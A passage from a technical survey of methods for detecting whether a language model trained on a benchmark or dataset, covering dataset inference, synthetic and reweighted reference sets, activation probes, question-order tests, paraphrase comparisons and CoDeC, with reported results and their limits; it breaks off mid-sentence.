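Dataset inference returns a p-value for one set, which does not show how often the method would be right across many sets. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) measures this by turning dataset inference into a classification task. It combines ten scores with a linear model and pools the results at four scales, from a sentence of about 43 tokens to a collection of 500 documents. The paper uses "paragraph" to mean a passage of up to 2,048 tokens, the most the model can process at once. The table shows AUCs for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, with members from the Pile's training split and non-members from its validation and test splits.

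| What the test classifies | Research papers (arXiv) | Wikipedia | Hacker News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.501 | 0.507 | 0.500 |
| Paragraph | 0.528 | 0.523 | 0.511 |
| Document | 0.697 | 0.560 | 0.513 |
| Collection of 500 documents | 0.943 | 0.844 | 0.709 |

Pooling within a document helps most for the arXiv papers because they average about 14,000 tokens and so contain many paragraphs. Most Wikipedia articles and Hacker News threads contain much less text to pool.

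Small differences in paragraph AUC can make a large difference to collection AUC. Across all of Puerto and colleagues' experiments, a paragraph AUC of 0.51 went with collection AUCs of 0.5 to 0.65, and a paragraph AUC of 0.53 with 0.6 to 0.9. They conclude that pooling becomes useful once the paragraph AUC exceeds 0.51. Of ten sources compared at the collection level on the same model, only arXiv and Wikipedia had AUCs above 0.71. Common Crawl pages reached 0.55 and GitHub code 0.497, although Maini and colleagues had detected both with p-values below 0.001. Maini and colleagues used a larger model, more scores and larger samples, which could explain the disagreement. Another possible explanation is that the extra scores picked up a difference between the member and non-member texts.

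The collection figures are also less certain than the number of collections suggests. The Pile has only about 4,800 non-member arXiv papers, too few for many separate collections of 500, so Puerto and colleagues drew 1,000 overlapping collections from the same pool. Any chance difference between the member and non-member pools therefore affects every collection. If each pool has 3,800 papers and each paper contributes one independent score, a typical chance difference would move the collection AUC to about 0.64 or 0.36 even with no membership signal. The arXiv result is well outside this range. The Hacker News result is not convincing, and its standard deviation over five repetitions was 0.34.

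Puerto and colleagues fitted the linear model on 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members. This gave them an advantage over someone auditing a commercial model, who rarely has any confirmed members. Maini and colleagues fitted their linear model on the suspect set itself.

Fine-tuning made pooling far more effective. When the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Wikipedia articles for four more passes, the AUC for collections of 500 articles was 0.997, compared with 0.665 for articles from its original pretraining. Detection from single sentences remained at chance. They also tested Phi-2, a small Microsoft model that they had fine-tuned to answer questions with step-by-step reasoning. The AUC was 0.79 for a single question and 0.99 for a set of 20. This test is closer to the case of a developer training directly on benchmark questions. However, every question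 in those sets had the same membership status, and a partly exposed benchmark is harder to detect.

### Random assignment

Disputes about whether the texts match are much easier to settle when the texts that enter the training data are chosen at random. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) applied this method at the scale of a real training stage. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues formed 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and how difficult they were for the model beforehand. They then repeated the 50-billion-token mid-training stage of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, inserting one randomly chosen document from each pair. The reference model came from Ai2's own run of that stage, which used the same data in the same order but without the insertions.

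The main analysis covers 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, with one document from each pair inserted once. Single documents were hard to identify even with this nearly ideal reference model. Comparing the two models' likelihoods gave an AUC of 0.767, but with one threshold for all sources, it found only 3.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate. A paired test that pooled the scores needed only 13 pairs to reach 80% power at the 5% significance level.

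| Reference model | Pairs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| Same run without the inserted documents | 13 |
| Ai2's run with the data in a different order | 14 |
| Published checkpoint from before mid-training | 87 |

The number of pairs required grows with the inverse square of the shift, so needing 87 pairs instead of 13 means the shift is about 2.6 times smaller relative to the noise. An outsider could not obtain the first reference model. The second requires a full training recipe, and the third is available only if the developer publishes checkpoints. Scores that used no reference model had AUCs within 0.07 of 0.5.

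These numbers do not translate directly to benchmark questions. The inserted copies averaged about 5,400 tokens, so each document pools evidence from thousands of predictions, while a school arithmetic problem has perhaps a hundred tokens. The researchers also placed each document at the start of the model's context window, which made detection easier. However, 89% of the average difference within pairs remained after they put both models through the full post-training recipe.

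The experiment also shows how much a poorly chosen reference set can mislead. Inserting an arXiv paper raised its average log-likelihood per token by 0.023 more than that of its held-out partner. But arXiv papers that the researchers never inserted also gained 0.042, apparently because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. An auditor who compared inserted papers with unseen texts from another source could mistake the effect of those other papers for evidence of membership. Similarly, a model trained on many arithmetic problems may predict an unseen arithmetic benchmark well.

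## Synthetic reference sets and corrections for text differences

Few benchmark creators held back a random share of their questions, so most auditors have no reference set that matches the suspect set. Zhao and colleagues propose creating one with Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, in which a language model writes new texts that resemble the suspect set and a statistical correction accounts for the remaining differences. The suspect model cannot have trained on these texts because they did not exist before the audit. However, a model's scores on machine-written text differ from its scores on human text even when it has trained on neither.

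### How machine-written text distorts the scores

Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, measured this effect on GPT-Neo 2.7B, an open model trained on the Pile. With human-written Wikipedia text as the non-members, the loss had an AUC of 0.66. They kept the same members but replaced each non-member with a continuation of its first 30 tokens generated by Llama 3.1. The AUC fell to 0.20, so the synthetic texts usually looked more like training data than the real training data did. Language models generate text by choosing words to which they assign a high probability, and other language models tend to assign those words a high probability too.

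An auditor who used the loss with such a reference set would probably miss contamination. Other scores, such as the zlib ratio, could instead lead an auditor to flag a clean model. The zlib ratio's AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.75 with Llama 3.1's texts and to 0.96 with an older Llama model's. The members were the same in every comparison, so the rise must come from the non-members' text. Naseh and Mireshghallah, however, take it as a sign that the zlib ratio is more robust.

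### Writing new endings for real texts

Zhao and colleagues tried four ways of producing the reference texts. They checked each with two blind classifiers, one based on word counts and one that also uses word order (a small network with GPT-2's design). The table gives the AUC for distinguishing the originals from the synthetic texts.

| Source of the synthetic texts | Word counts | Words in order |
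|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 paraphrases the original | 0.762 | 0.990 |
| GPT-4 completes a truncated original | 0.792 | 0.992 |
| A generator trained to prefer human text to its own | 0.502 | 0.589 |
| A generator fine-tuned on the suspect texts completes short snippets | 0.500 | 0.522 |

GPT-4 overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover", which helped distinguish its text from the originals. The third method's text passed the word-count check but failed the stricter check. The fourth method produced the text closest to the originals.

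1. Cut the suspect documents into snippets of 32 or 64 tokens. Limit the number from each document so that a few long ones do not dominate.
2. Shuffle the snippets and set 2,000 of them aside.
3. Fine-tune a generator, here the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, on the remaining snippets.
4. Cut each of the 2,000 snippets in two and have the generator complete the first part.
5. Use the real endings as the suspect set and the generated endings as the reference set.

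In one example, a real patent describes a portable device for transporting and retaining "elongate items of athletic equipment such as hockey sticks". The generated text continues from the same opening with "multiple pairs of basketballs".

The split in step 2 deliberately allows snippets from one document to land on both sides, so that the generator learns each document's subject and vocabulary. The two endings in a pair also share a topic and a position in the sentence, which removes much of the variation between posts that had misled dataset inference on the single author's blog. However, the generator trains on its snippets for 100 passes and may reuse phrases from the suspect documents. If the suspect model was trained on those documents, some phrases in the reference endings would also have been in its training data, and the test would lose power.

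### Subtracting the text difference

Even the best generator leaves small differences between the synthetic texts and the texts being tested, and these are enough to make an ordinary test unreliable. When Zhao and colleagues ran dataset inference with their synthetic reference set and no correction, it flagged both training texts and unseen texts as training data, with p-values below 0.001 for both.

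Their correction builds on *PANORAMIA* (Kazmi, Lautraite and colleagues, 2024), which used synthetic non-members to measure privacy leaks. The auditor trains two classifiers to distinguish 1,000 real endings from 1,000 generated ones. The text classifier receives only the ending, while the combined classifier receives the text classifier's result and the suspect model's membership scores. These scores should make the real endings easier to recognise if the suspect model trained on them, and should add no useful information beyond the text if it did not.

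Each classifier outputs the probability that an ending is generated. The auditor applies both to another 1,000 pairs. For a generated ending g and the real ending r of the same snippet, the gaps are:

text gap = c_text(g) − c_text(r)

combined gap = c_comb(g) − c_comb(r)

The null hypothesis is that the combined gap is no larger on average:

H₀: E[c_comb(g) − c_comb(r)] ≤ E[c_text(g) − c_text(r)]

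Suppose the text classifier gives generated endings an average probability of 0.52 and real ones 0.48, while the combined classifier gives 0.55 and 0.45. The gaps are 0.04 and 0.10, and only the difference between them, 0.06, counts as evidence of training. The auditor uses a one-sided t-test to check whether this difference could be due to chance, then repeats the test with several random seeds and combines the p-values.

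These gaps depend on how confident the classifiers are as well as on how much information they have. If the combined classifier only moved the text classifier's probabilities from 0.52 and 0.48 to 0.56 and 0.44, the gap would triple but the AUC would stay the same. An auditor should therefore report both classifiers' AUCs alongside the p-value.

### Why the weights must be positive

The combined classifier adds up its inputs with learned weights, and each weight has to lie between 0 and 1. To enforce this, Zhao and colleagues let the learning procedure choose any number v and pass it through the sigmoid function:

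w = 1 / (1 + e^(−v))

They set up the membership scores so that training on a text should lower them. In their example, a model that trained on the real ending gives it a score of 0.54 and the generated ending 0.55. A model that did not train on the real ending gives it 0.58 and the generated ending 0.56. The generated ending scores lower here because generated text is often simpler and easier to predict. A classifier with unconstrained weights could give this score a weight of −1 and so wrongly treat the real ending's higher score as evidence of training. If the weights must be positive, the best the classifier can do is give the score a weight near zero.

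The constraint can also hide contamination. If the generated endings are easier by 0.02 and training lowers the real endings' score by only 0.01, the real endings still score higher, and the classifier discards a genuine signal. When the text difference shifts scores in the same direction as training, as it did with the zlib ratio in Naseh and Mireshghallah's experiment, the constraint doesn't help, and only the text classifier protects against the error.

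When Zhao and colleagues ran tests without the constraint, the verdicts stayed the same, but the p-values moved closer together. On the blog, the p-value fell from 0.13 to 0.08 for unseen posts and rose from 0.01 to 0.02 for training posts.

### Results and the choice of threshold

Zhao and colleagues tested the full method on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with 16 subsets of the Pile, using a threshold of 0.05. They ran it once on training texts and once on unseen texts from each subset, and all 32 verdicts were correct. The table shows six of the subsets. Each cell gives the AUC of the text classifier, the AUC of the combined classifier and the p-value.

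| Subset | Training texts | Unseen texts |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.560, 0.568, p = 0.04 | 0.549, 0.524, p = 1.00 |
| PhilPapers (philosophy papers) | 0.551, 0.591, p < 0.001 | 0.611, 0.560, p = 0.99 |
| FreeLaw (court opinions) | 0.528, 0.584, p < 0.001 | 0.514, 0.539, p = 0.09 |
| EuroParl (parliamentary debates) | 0.510, 0.570, p < 0.001 | 0.514, 0.539, p = 0.07 |
| GitHub | 0.536, 0.557, p = 0.003 | 0.539, 0.554, p = 0.07 |
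| Stack Exchange | 0.543, 0.601, p < 0.001 | 0.530, 0.550, p = 0.06 |

The perfect result requires a threshold between about 0.04 and 0.06, which an auditor could not have known in advance. Four of the 16 unseen sets have p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, and a fifth, from PubMed Central, has a p-value of 0.11. With the threshold of 0.1 that Maini and colleagues used for the original test, the method would have wrongly identified four unseen sets as training data. With a threshold of 0.01, it would have missed at least two of the training sets.

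A valid test at the 0.1 threshold would flag one or two of 16 clean sets on average, so flagging four could be chance. But the AUCs suggest that the correction is incomplete. The combined classifier outperformed the text classifier on seven of the 16 unseen sets, although membership scores should not have helped there. On GitHub, these scores raised the AUC by 0.021 for training texts and 0.015 for unseen ones, a difference of only 0.006.

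On the other nine unseen sets, the combined classifier did worse than the text classifier, even though it received the text classifier's result as an input. Its positive weights and limited training data evidently prevent it from using that input fully. This makes false positives less likely on those sets, but the comparison therefore does not cleanly isolate the effect of membership.

Larger models gave similar results, with p-values of 0.05 for the unseen FreeLaw texts on the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter versions of Pythia. Zhao and colleagues also used a different setting for removing outliers at each model size, from 0.2 for the smallest model to 0.01 for the largest. Someone auditing a single model with undisclosed training data would have no known cases to guide that choice.

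### What the correction assumes

The correction assumes that the text classifier detects all the differences between the original and generated text. Zhao and colleagues use a two-layer network trained from scratch on 2,000 short endings, while the suspect model has learned from a vast corpus. The suspect model's loss may reflect something the text classifier cannot detect, such as an odd phrase or an implausible fact in a generated ending. The combined classifier would then outperform the text classifier for reasons unrelated to membership.

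Using a larger text classifier did not help. A fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters had an AUC of 0.532, compared with 0.533 for the two-layer network, and Zhao and colleagues warn that large classifiers overfit when the author can supply only a little text. Kazmi and colleagues instead strengthened their baseline by adding the loss of a helper model trained on synthetic data. This loss gives the baseline the same kind of information as the suspect model's loss, but without any membership signal. They state that their measurement is close to a true lower bound on leakage only if the baseline performs well.

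When a benchmark has calculated answers, the generator may make arithmetic errors in the synthetic versions. A competent model then assigns higher probability to the real endings whether or not it trained on them, and a small text classifier cannot learn arithmetic from 2,000 examples. The positive weights do not prevent this error, because the difference has the same direction as a membership signal. The Pile's generated maths problems did not cause a false positive, but the model in that test was small and may have been poor at arithmetic.

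The method also assumes that the suspect set is large enough to train a generator. In the Pile experiments, the limits on documents and snippets allowed 13,200 to about 98,000 snippets per subset. A benchmark of 1,000 questions of 100 tokens each yields only about 3,100 snippets of 32 tokens, which leaves about 1,100 for training after the auditor sets 2,000 aside. Zarzecki and colleagues found that generators trained on benchmark-sized samples produce endings that are too easy to recognise.

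Even with enough data, synthetic references can reduce the test's power. Kazmi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text for 37 passes and measured leakage on a scale where zero means none was detectable. Their classifier scored 1.04 with real non-members but only 0.22 with synthetic ones, with an uncertainty of 0.37, so the second result was not distinguishable from zero.

### Reweighting real texts

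An auditor who has real unseen texts of roughly the right kind can correct for the mismatch without generating anything. Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, borrow a method from medical statistics, where researchers often have to compare treated and untreated patients who differ in other ways. They train a classifier to estimate π, the probability that a text belongs to the member set, from the text alone. With sets of equal size, each non-member then receives this weight:

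weight = π / (1 − π)

A non-member that closely resembles the members, with π = 0.8, gets a weight of 4, while one with π = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.25. The weighted non-members should then resemble the members as a group, so any remaining gap in scores should come from training.

Even and colleagues tested this on a 70-million-parameter Pythia model that they fine-tuned on half of the titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration. With titles from the second Trump administration as non-members, the loss had an AUC above 0.95. Reweighting reduced it to about 0.6, which matched the result when the other half of the Biden titles were the non-members. Reweighting also removed most of the apparent signal on several Pile subsets where deduplication had made the non-members unusual.

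The method requires overlap, meaning that every kind of text in the member set must also have some chance of appearing among the non-members. If a benchmark consists of geometry problems and the reference set has none, weighting cannot correct the mismatch. If the reference set has only two, they receive very large weights and the estimate becomes unstable. The text classifier must also capture every relevant difference, as in Post-Hoc Dataset Inference. Although Even and colleagues designed the correction to evaluate attacks on known members, an auditor could apply the same weights to a suspect set. The auditor would still have to defend both assumptions.

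### Looking inside the model

The corrections so far use a model's output probabilities. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) instead looks for traces of training in the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a text. At each layer, Braun trains a linear classifier, or probe, to tell suspect questions from reference questions. The probe uses activations from the end of the question, before the answer appears, because it might otherwise detect how well the model answers, which can differ between the two sets for reasons other than training.

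Braun's first idea was to subtract what a control classifier achieves with nuisance features, which reflect text differences rather than training. They include character sequences, text length and loss statistics from an independent model:

excess at a layer = accuracy of the probe − accuracy of the control classifier

This failed in simulations without contamination. As the number of control features grew from 96 to 1,200, the false positive rate rose from 0.03 to 0.99. With more features but the same amount of data, the control classifier became less accurate, so subtracting its accuracy left a larger excess. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference faces a similar risk, because it can attribute text differences to membership if its text classifier fits poorly.

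Braun therefore tests how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer:

T = Σ w × (accuracy − placebo accuracy), summed over layers, where the weights w add up to zero

The weights add up to zero, so anything that raises accuracy equally at every layer cancels out, including the choice of control features. The placebo accuracy comes from splitting unseen texts into two groups that differ on the surface about as much as the suspect and reference sets do. Suppose three layers have weights of −1, 0 and 1. If the probe's accuracy rises from 0.55 at the first layer to 0.62 at the last, and the placebo's rises from 0.55 to 0.59, then T is 0.07 − 0.04 = 0.03. Braun shuffles the labels many times and refits the probe each time to judge whether T could be due to chance.

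The method needs access to the model's internals and a reference set twice the size of the suspect set. The two sets must still match, so the method does not solve the problem of the missing reference set. On WikiMIA, the control classifier reached an accuracy of about 0.86 without using the model, and the procedure returned no verdict.

The method gave no significant result in four audits on better-matched sets, which compared training and validation texts from the Pile on two small Pythia models. Braun treats these as successful negative controls, since other methods are also close to chance on such data. But the models had trained on the suspect texts, so for an auditor all four are missed detections.

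A harder test used a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose creators had deliberately added a random part of PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, to its pretraining data. Some questions appeared 7 times in the data for one version of the model and 50 times in the data for another. Braun ran four audits, using two lengths of text for each version. One gave a p-value of 0.0075, but it was for the version trained on 7 copies, and 50 copies should leave a stronger trace.

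The placebo explains this result. When Braun repeated the placebo split with different random seeds, the correction varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the statistic did under label shuffling. Allowing for this extra uncertainty raised the p-value to 0.0745, above Braun's threshold of 0.05. The t-test in Post-Hoc Dataset Inference likewise treats its two fitted classifiers as fixed. Only the repetition with different random seeds accounts for any of the uncertainty in the correction.

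## Tests that use the benchmark as its own reference

With a synthetic or reweighted reference set, the auditor still has to compare two sets of texts and estimate how they differ. Other tests need no second set because they alter the benchmark itself, by shuffling its questions, rewording them, or placing one question in front of another. Instead of the IID assumption, each test relies on an assumption about how the alteration affects a model that has not trained on the benchmark.

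### The order test

Benchmark creators usually publish the questions in a file, in a fixed order. A model that has trained on the file several times may have learned this order, and should then give it an unusually high probability. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a test based on this idea. The test assumes that the questions are exchangeable, meaning that every order was equally likely when the creators made the file.

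A benchmark of four questions has 24 possible orders. The auditor joins the questions into one text in each order and computes the model's log-likelihood for each text. Even a model that never saw the file will give some orders a higher probability than others, perhaps because they put similar questions side by side. But if the creators chose the order at random, they had a 1 in 24 chance of choosing that model's most probable one. If the published order ranks first, the p-value is therefore 1/24, or 0.042. If it ranks third, the p-value is 3/24, or 0.125.

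This reasoning holds for any model and for questions of any difficulty, because the same questions appear on both sides of the comparison. A real benchmark has too many orders to try them all, so the auditor samples m random shuffles:

p = (number of shuffles more likely than the published order + 1) / (m + 1)

If two of 99 shuffles are more likely than the published order, the p-value is 3/100, or 0.03. With m shuffles, the p-value can't be lower than 1/(m + 1), so reaching one in a million would require running the model on the whole benchmark about a million times. For a low p-value, the published order also has to be more likely than nearly all the shuffles, including any that happen to put near-duplicates together.

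Oren and colleagues therefore use a faster version for most of their results.

1. Cut the file into shards, which are blocks of neighbouring questions.
2. For each shard, compute the log-likelihood of the published order and subtract the average over random shuffles of the same questions.
3. Run a one-sided t-test on whether these differences are above zero on average.

Suppose 1,000 questions are split into 50 shards of 20, and the published order scores 1.5 higher than the shuffled orders on average, with a standard deviation of 5 across shards. The test statistic is 1.5 / (5 / √50) = 2.1, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. The sharded test can reach tiny p-values with a few dozen shuffles per shard, but it controls the false positive rate only approximately, and its proof assumes that the questions are independent. The permutation test controls that rate for any exchangeable benchmark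 of any size.

### How many copies the order test needs

To measure the test's power, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch on 20 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia. They inserted ten test sets into the training data, most with about 1,000 questions, after shuffling each set to make it exchangeable.

| Copies in the training data | Test sets | p-values of the sharded test |
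|---|---|---|
| 1 | BoolQ, HellaSwag, OpenbookQA | 0.156, 0.478, 0.462 |
| 10 | MNLI, TruthfulQA, Natural Questions | All below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 50 | PIQA and two MMLU subjects | Too small to tell from zero |
| 100 | One MMLU subject | Too small to tell from zero |

The test missed all three sets that occurred once and detected the other seven. In a second run with one to seven copies, it began to detect some sets at two copies, and Oren and colleagues put the threshold for reliable detection at about four. In their conference slides, they report a detection rate of around 50% for two to four copies and call low copy counts a major open problem.

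Failing to detect a single copy may matter little, because ten or fewer copies of MATH barely changed scores in the experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues. That experiment and the order test experiment used different models and benchmarks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the order test can detect some pretraining leaks that are too small to change scores much.

A more serious limitation is that the training data must keep the benchmark's order. Fine-tuning usually treats each question as a separate example and shuffles the examples, so the model never learns which question follows which. The test will then probably detect nothing, even if the model trained on every question many times. It will also tend to miss reworded questions and leaks through web pages that quote only a few questions.

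An auditor could apply the same logic to the answer options within each multiple-choice question, since four options can be arranged in 24 orders. Shuffling the questions would not hide this signal. However, the test requires the benchmark's creators to have ordered the options at random, and they have not done so if they listed numerical options by size or put an option such as "none of the above" last.

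### Order tests on public models

Oren and colleagues ran the sharded test on LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL. On seven benchmarks, including GSM8K and PIQA, only one of the 28 p-values was below 0.05. Mistral had a p-value of 0.001 on the easy part of ARC, a set of school science questions. They note that this is at the edge of significance after correcting for the number of tests, and they do not treat it as proof.

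They also infer from the inserted test sets that the four models are unlikely to have been trained on most of these benchmarks more than two to ten times. This inference applies only to copies in the published order. It also assumes that the models memorize order about as well as the 1.4-billion-parameter test model, which was trained on much less other text alongside the benchmarks.

The researchers checked whether the benchmarks were exchangeable by running the test on BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical text from PubMed. BioMedLM could not have seen the benchmarks, so a low p-value would have to come from the order of the questions or from chance. None of its p-values on the seven benchmarks was significant.

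MMLU, which consists of 57 subject files, did not pass this check. On high-school world history and European history, BioMedLM's p-values were too small to distinguish from zero. So were those of GPT-2 XL, which was released before MMLU. This is probably because several history questions refer to the same source passage and are next to each other in the file. Any competent model will give that order a higher probability than a shuffled one.

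Oren and colleagues removed the 14 files on which either LLaMA2 or Mistral gave a positive result, then combined each model's p-values for the other 43. This gave a combined p-value of 0.014 for LLaMA2 and 0.011 for Mistral. They describe these figures as heuristic evidence, since the filter may have missed other files with a meaningful order and the p-values they combined are not independent.

The same problem could explain many of the positive results in *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a study of multilingual benchmarks. It ran the order test with a threshold of 0.001 and reported contamination in every model tested except the Gemma base model. One of the benchmarks was XQuAD, which asks several questions about each passage. If the file keeps those questions together, a model can assign the published order a higher probability than shuffled orders without having trained on it. A model trained before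 the benchmark was published would be a suitable control.

Benchmark creators can remove this doubt for future audits by shuffling the questions before publication and announcing that they did, as Oren and colleagues recommend.

### Comparing each question with a reworded twin

*PaCoST* (Zhang, Lin and Wan, 2024) compares a model's confidence on each benchmark question with its confidence on a paraphrase. The method is meant to work even when the training loss was computed only on the answers, as it often is in fine-tuning. A multiple-choice answer may be a single letter, so scores such as Min-K% are then computed from very little text.

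The test has four steps.

1. A language model, here the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, rewords each question. The correct answer stays the same.
2. The suspect model answers both versions.
3. The auditor shows the suspect model each question with its own answer and asks whether the answer is correct. The probability of "Yes" is the confidence, c for the original and c′ for the twin.
4. A paired t-test checks whether the difference d = c − c′ is above zero on average:

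t = average of d / (standard deviation of d / √n)

Pairing removes the variation between easy and hard questions, so the test can detect small differences. If confidence on 400 questions is on average 2 percentage points higher for the originals, and the differences have a standard deviation of 20 points, then t = 0.02 / (0.20 / 20) = 2 and the one-sided p-value is about 0.02.

For validation, Zhang and colleagues used WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark about hazardous knowledge that came out after the models they tested. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 and a Mistral chat model on the answers to 1,000 of its questions.

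| Model | Questions used in fine-tuning | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, fine-tuned | p = 6 × 10⁻⁸ | p = 0.92 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | p = 2 × 10⁻⁴ | p = 0.75 |
| Llama 2, original | p = 0.12 | p = 0.92 |
| Mistral, original | p = 0.46 | p = 0.72 |

All eight verdicts were correct at the 0.05 threshold, and they remained correct with only 100 questions from each group. But the contamination came from direct fine-tuning on the benchmark, which leaves a much stronger trace than a few copies in a pretraining corpus.

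The researchers then tested ten public models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, on samples of 400 questions from six benchmarks. They name the models but do not say which results belong to which model. Of the 60 p-values, 24 were below 0.05, compared with about three expected by chance if no model had been trained on the benchmarks and the test was valid. They conclude that almost all the models and benchmarks are suspect to some degree.

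This conclusion requires the original and its twin to be exchangeable for a clean model, meaning that randomly swapping the labels "original" and "twin" would not change the distribution of the differences. They may not be, because a benchmark's creators wrote and checked the originals, while a fairly small language model wrote the twins. If some twins are vaguer or contain mistakes, a clean model will be less confident about them. Nik Khah's experiment with near-synonyms showed that changing even one word usually raises the loss. Confidence in an answer is probably less sensitive to wording than loss is, but wording may still affect it.

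Zhang and colleagues checked the paraphrases with human annotators and an automatic measure of similarity. The unmodified models' results on WMDP are better evidence of the paraphrases' quality, since poor paraphrases should have lowered the p-values there too. However, they cover only one benchmark, and some of the six benchmarks used to test the public models are much harder to reword. The answer to a WinoGrande question can depend on a single word. In HellaSwag, the task is to choose the best continuation of a passage, so a correct ending may fit a reworded passage less well.

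Every model received the same twins, so a badly reworded benchmark could produce several false positives at once. Six of the ten models had p-values below 0.05 on the easy part of ARC, which could reflect widespread contamination or a flaw in the twins. Poor rewording alone does not easily explain why the results vary between models (the p-values on HellaSwag range from 3 × 10⁻¹³ to 0.63). Running the same pairs on a model older than each benchmark would help to separate the two explanations.

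Contamination can also raise confidence on the twins. When Opoku and Banahene leaked GSM8K questions into fine-tuning data, most of the gain in accuracy carried over to paraphrases. A test that subtracts accuracy on the paraphrases from accuracy on the originals would measure only the remaining 6 points. Benchmark creators can make the versions exchangeable by preparing several before release and randomly choosing which to publish. A later section covers a related approach that uses watermarked rephrasings.

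### CoDeC: adding another example from the same dataset

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context. Like ReCaLL, CoDeC measures how a prefix changes the probability a model assigns to a text. CoDeC takes the prefix from the suspect dataset, whereas ReCaLL needs one the model has not seen.

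For a text x and another example c from the same dataset, the auditor computes the change in the average log-probability per token:

Δ(x) = log-probability of x after c − log-probability of x alone

CoDeC score = share of texts for which Δ(x) is below zero

If the changes for four questions are +0.20, +0.10, +0.02 and −0.05, one of the four is negative, so the score is 25%. Zawalski and colleagues ignore the first ten tokens of each text, where the switch from one example to the next causes disruption, and average Δ over five random choices of prefix.

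The method assumes that an extra example from a dataset helps a model that was not trained on it, because the example reveals the dataset's format, style and vocabulary. A model that was trained on the dataset already has this information, and the extra example may disturb its memory of the text. In one case, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, which was not trained on GSM8K, was given two GSM8K problems, and putting the first before the second made most of the second problem's tokens more probable. With two physics abstracts from the Pile, which Pythia was trained on, nearly all the tokens of the second became less probable.

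Zawalski and colleagues tested 13 models of 410 million to 56 billion parameters with known training data. Nearly all the datasets from the models' training corpora scored above 80%, and nearly all unseen datasets scored below 60%. They treat a score above 80% as strong evidence of contamination, a score below 60% as no evidence, and anything between as ambiguous. These thresholds are based on the datasets tested and have no known false positive rate. They also recommend comparing several models on the same dataset, because a very varied dataset can score 60% on a model that was not trained on it when one example is little help in predicting the next.

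CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.896 for the zlib ratio and 0.785 for Min-K%. Each dataset received a single score, and the AUC compares those scores. The seen datasets for the Pile models were parts of the Pile such as Wikipedia, GitHub and arXiv. The unseen ones were newer benchmarks, recent news, product reviews, three books and a computer's system log. The two groups therefore differed in kind of text as well as in membership, so the result does not show whether CoDeC can distinguish a benchmark's training split from its test split. A later section reports results on matched splits.

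### Why CoDeC responds to related data

The training history of OLMo 7B suggests that CoDeC measures a model's familiarity with a kind of text. Zawalski and colleagues computed CoDeC scores for checkpoints throughout training and found that the scores were close to their final values after 10,000 of 477,000 steps. If the data were evenly mixed, the model had trained on only about 2% of each dataset by then. It could not have memorised most of the examples tested, but it had seen enough similar text to learn what such examples look like.

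Fine-tuning gave similar results. After the researchers fine-tuned Pythia on part of MMLU, its score was also high on MMLU questions it had not trained on. Training on rephrased questions raised the score on the originals. The score rose slightly on other question-and-answer benchmarks and not at all on books.

Zawalski and colleagues count this response to related data as a strength. They compare a model to a mathematician who prepares for an olympiad by solving all its past problems. The mathematician learns the competition's habits, for example that every stated assumption is needed, so their score overstates their general ability. On this view, training on imitations of a benchmark undermines its score much as training on the benchmark does, and an auditor should want to detect both. This sensitivity is an advantage over loss-based tests, which tend to miss training on reworded versions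 of the benchmark's problems.

A high CoDeC score cannot show which data the model trained on. Training on a benchmark's published training split also makes the test split more familiar to the model, so CoDeC could flag a developer who never used the test questions. Zawalski and colleagues accept that a high score does not prove that a dataset was in the training corpus.

In one case, CoDeC did distinguish GSM8K's training split from its test split, giving a Qwen 2.5 model 100% on the training split and 27% on the test split. The model's developers say they trained on the training split and excluded questions that overlapped heavily with the test split. So familiarity with a benchmark's format does not always produce a high score, and direct exposure to its questions can raise the score a great deal.

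The same model family also shows how the method can miss exposure. On the GSM8K training split, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 68%, but the 72-billion-parameter version scored 45%, well inside the range for unseen data. Zawalski and colleagues suggest that large models rely less on memorisation. If so, a low score may indicate that exposure had little effect, but it does not rule out exposure.

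Heavy tuning for chat can produce the opposite error. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset. The researchers found that it tended to end the text and switch to a chat or reasoning format, so any prefix lowered its confidence, even an exact copy of the text being tested. When they applied CoDeC to more than 40 recent models, most scores on popular benchmarks were below 80%. They treat unusually high scores as possible signs of partial leakage or of training on closely related data.

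### Two relatives with different access

*How Contaminated Is Your Benchmark?* (Choi, Khanov and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Kernel Divergence Score, which needs more access to the model than CoDeC does. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) presents a black-box audit that needs less access than CoDeC. Both methods rest on the general idea that new information from a dataset changes a model less, or less helpfully, if the model has already learned the dataset.

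| Method | Access | Assumption | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoDeC | Probability of each supplied token | Another example usually helps with unseen data | Share of texts that become less probable |
| Kernel Divergence Score | The weights, with enough computing power to fine-tune | Fine-tuning changes unseen examples more than seen ones | A relative score for ranking benchmarks |
| Lau and colleagues' audit | The next token after text that the auditor supplies | Other examples correct more predictions than they spoil on unseen data | Share of changed predictions that became wrong |

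Choi and colleagues fine-tune the suspect model on the benchmark for one pass. Before and after, they extract an embedding z for each example and compute how similar every pair of examples is:
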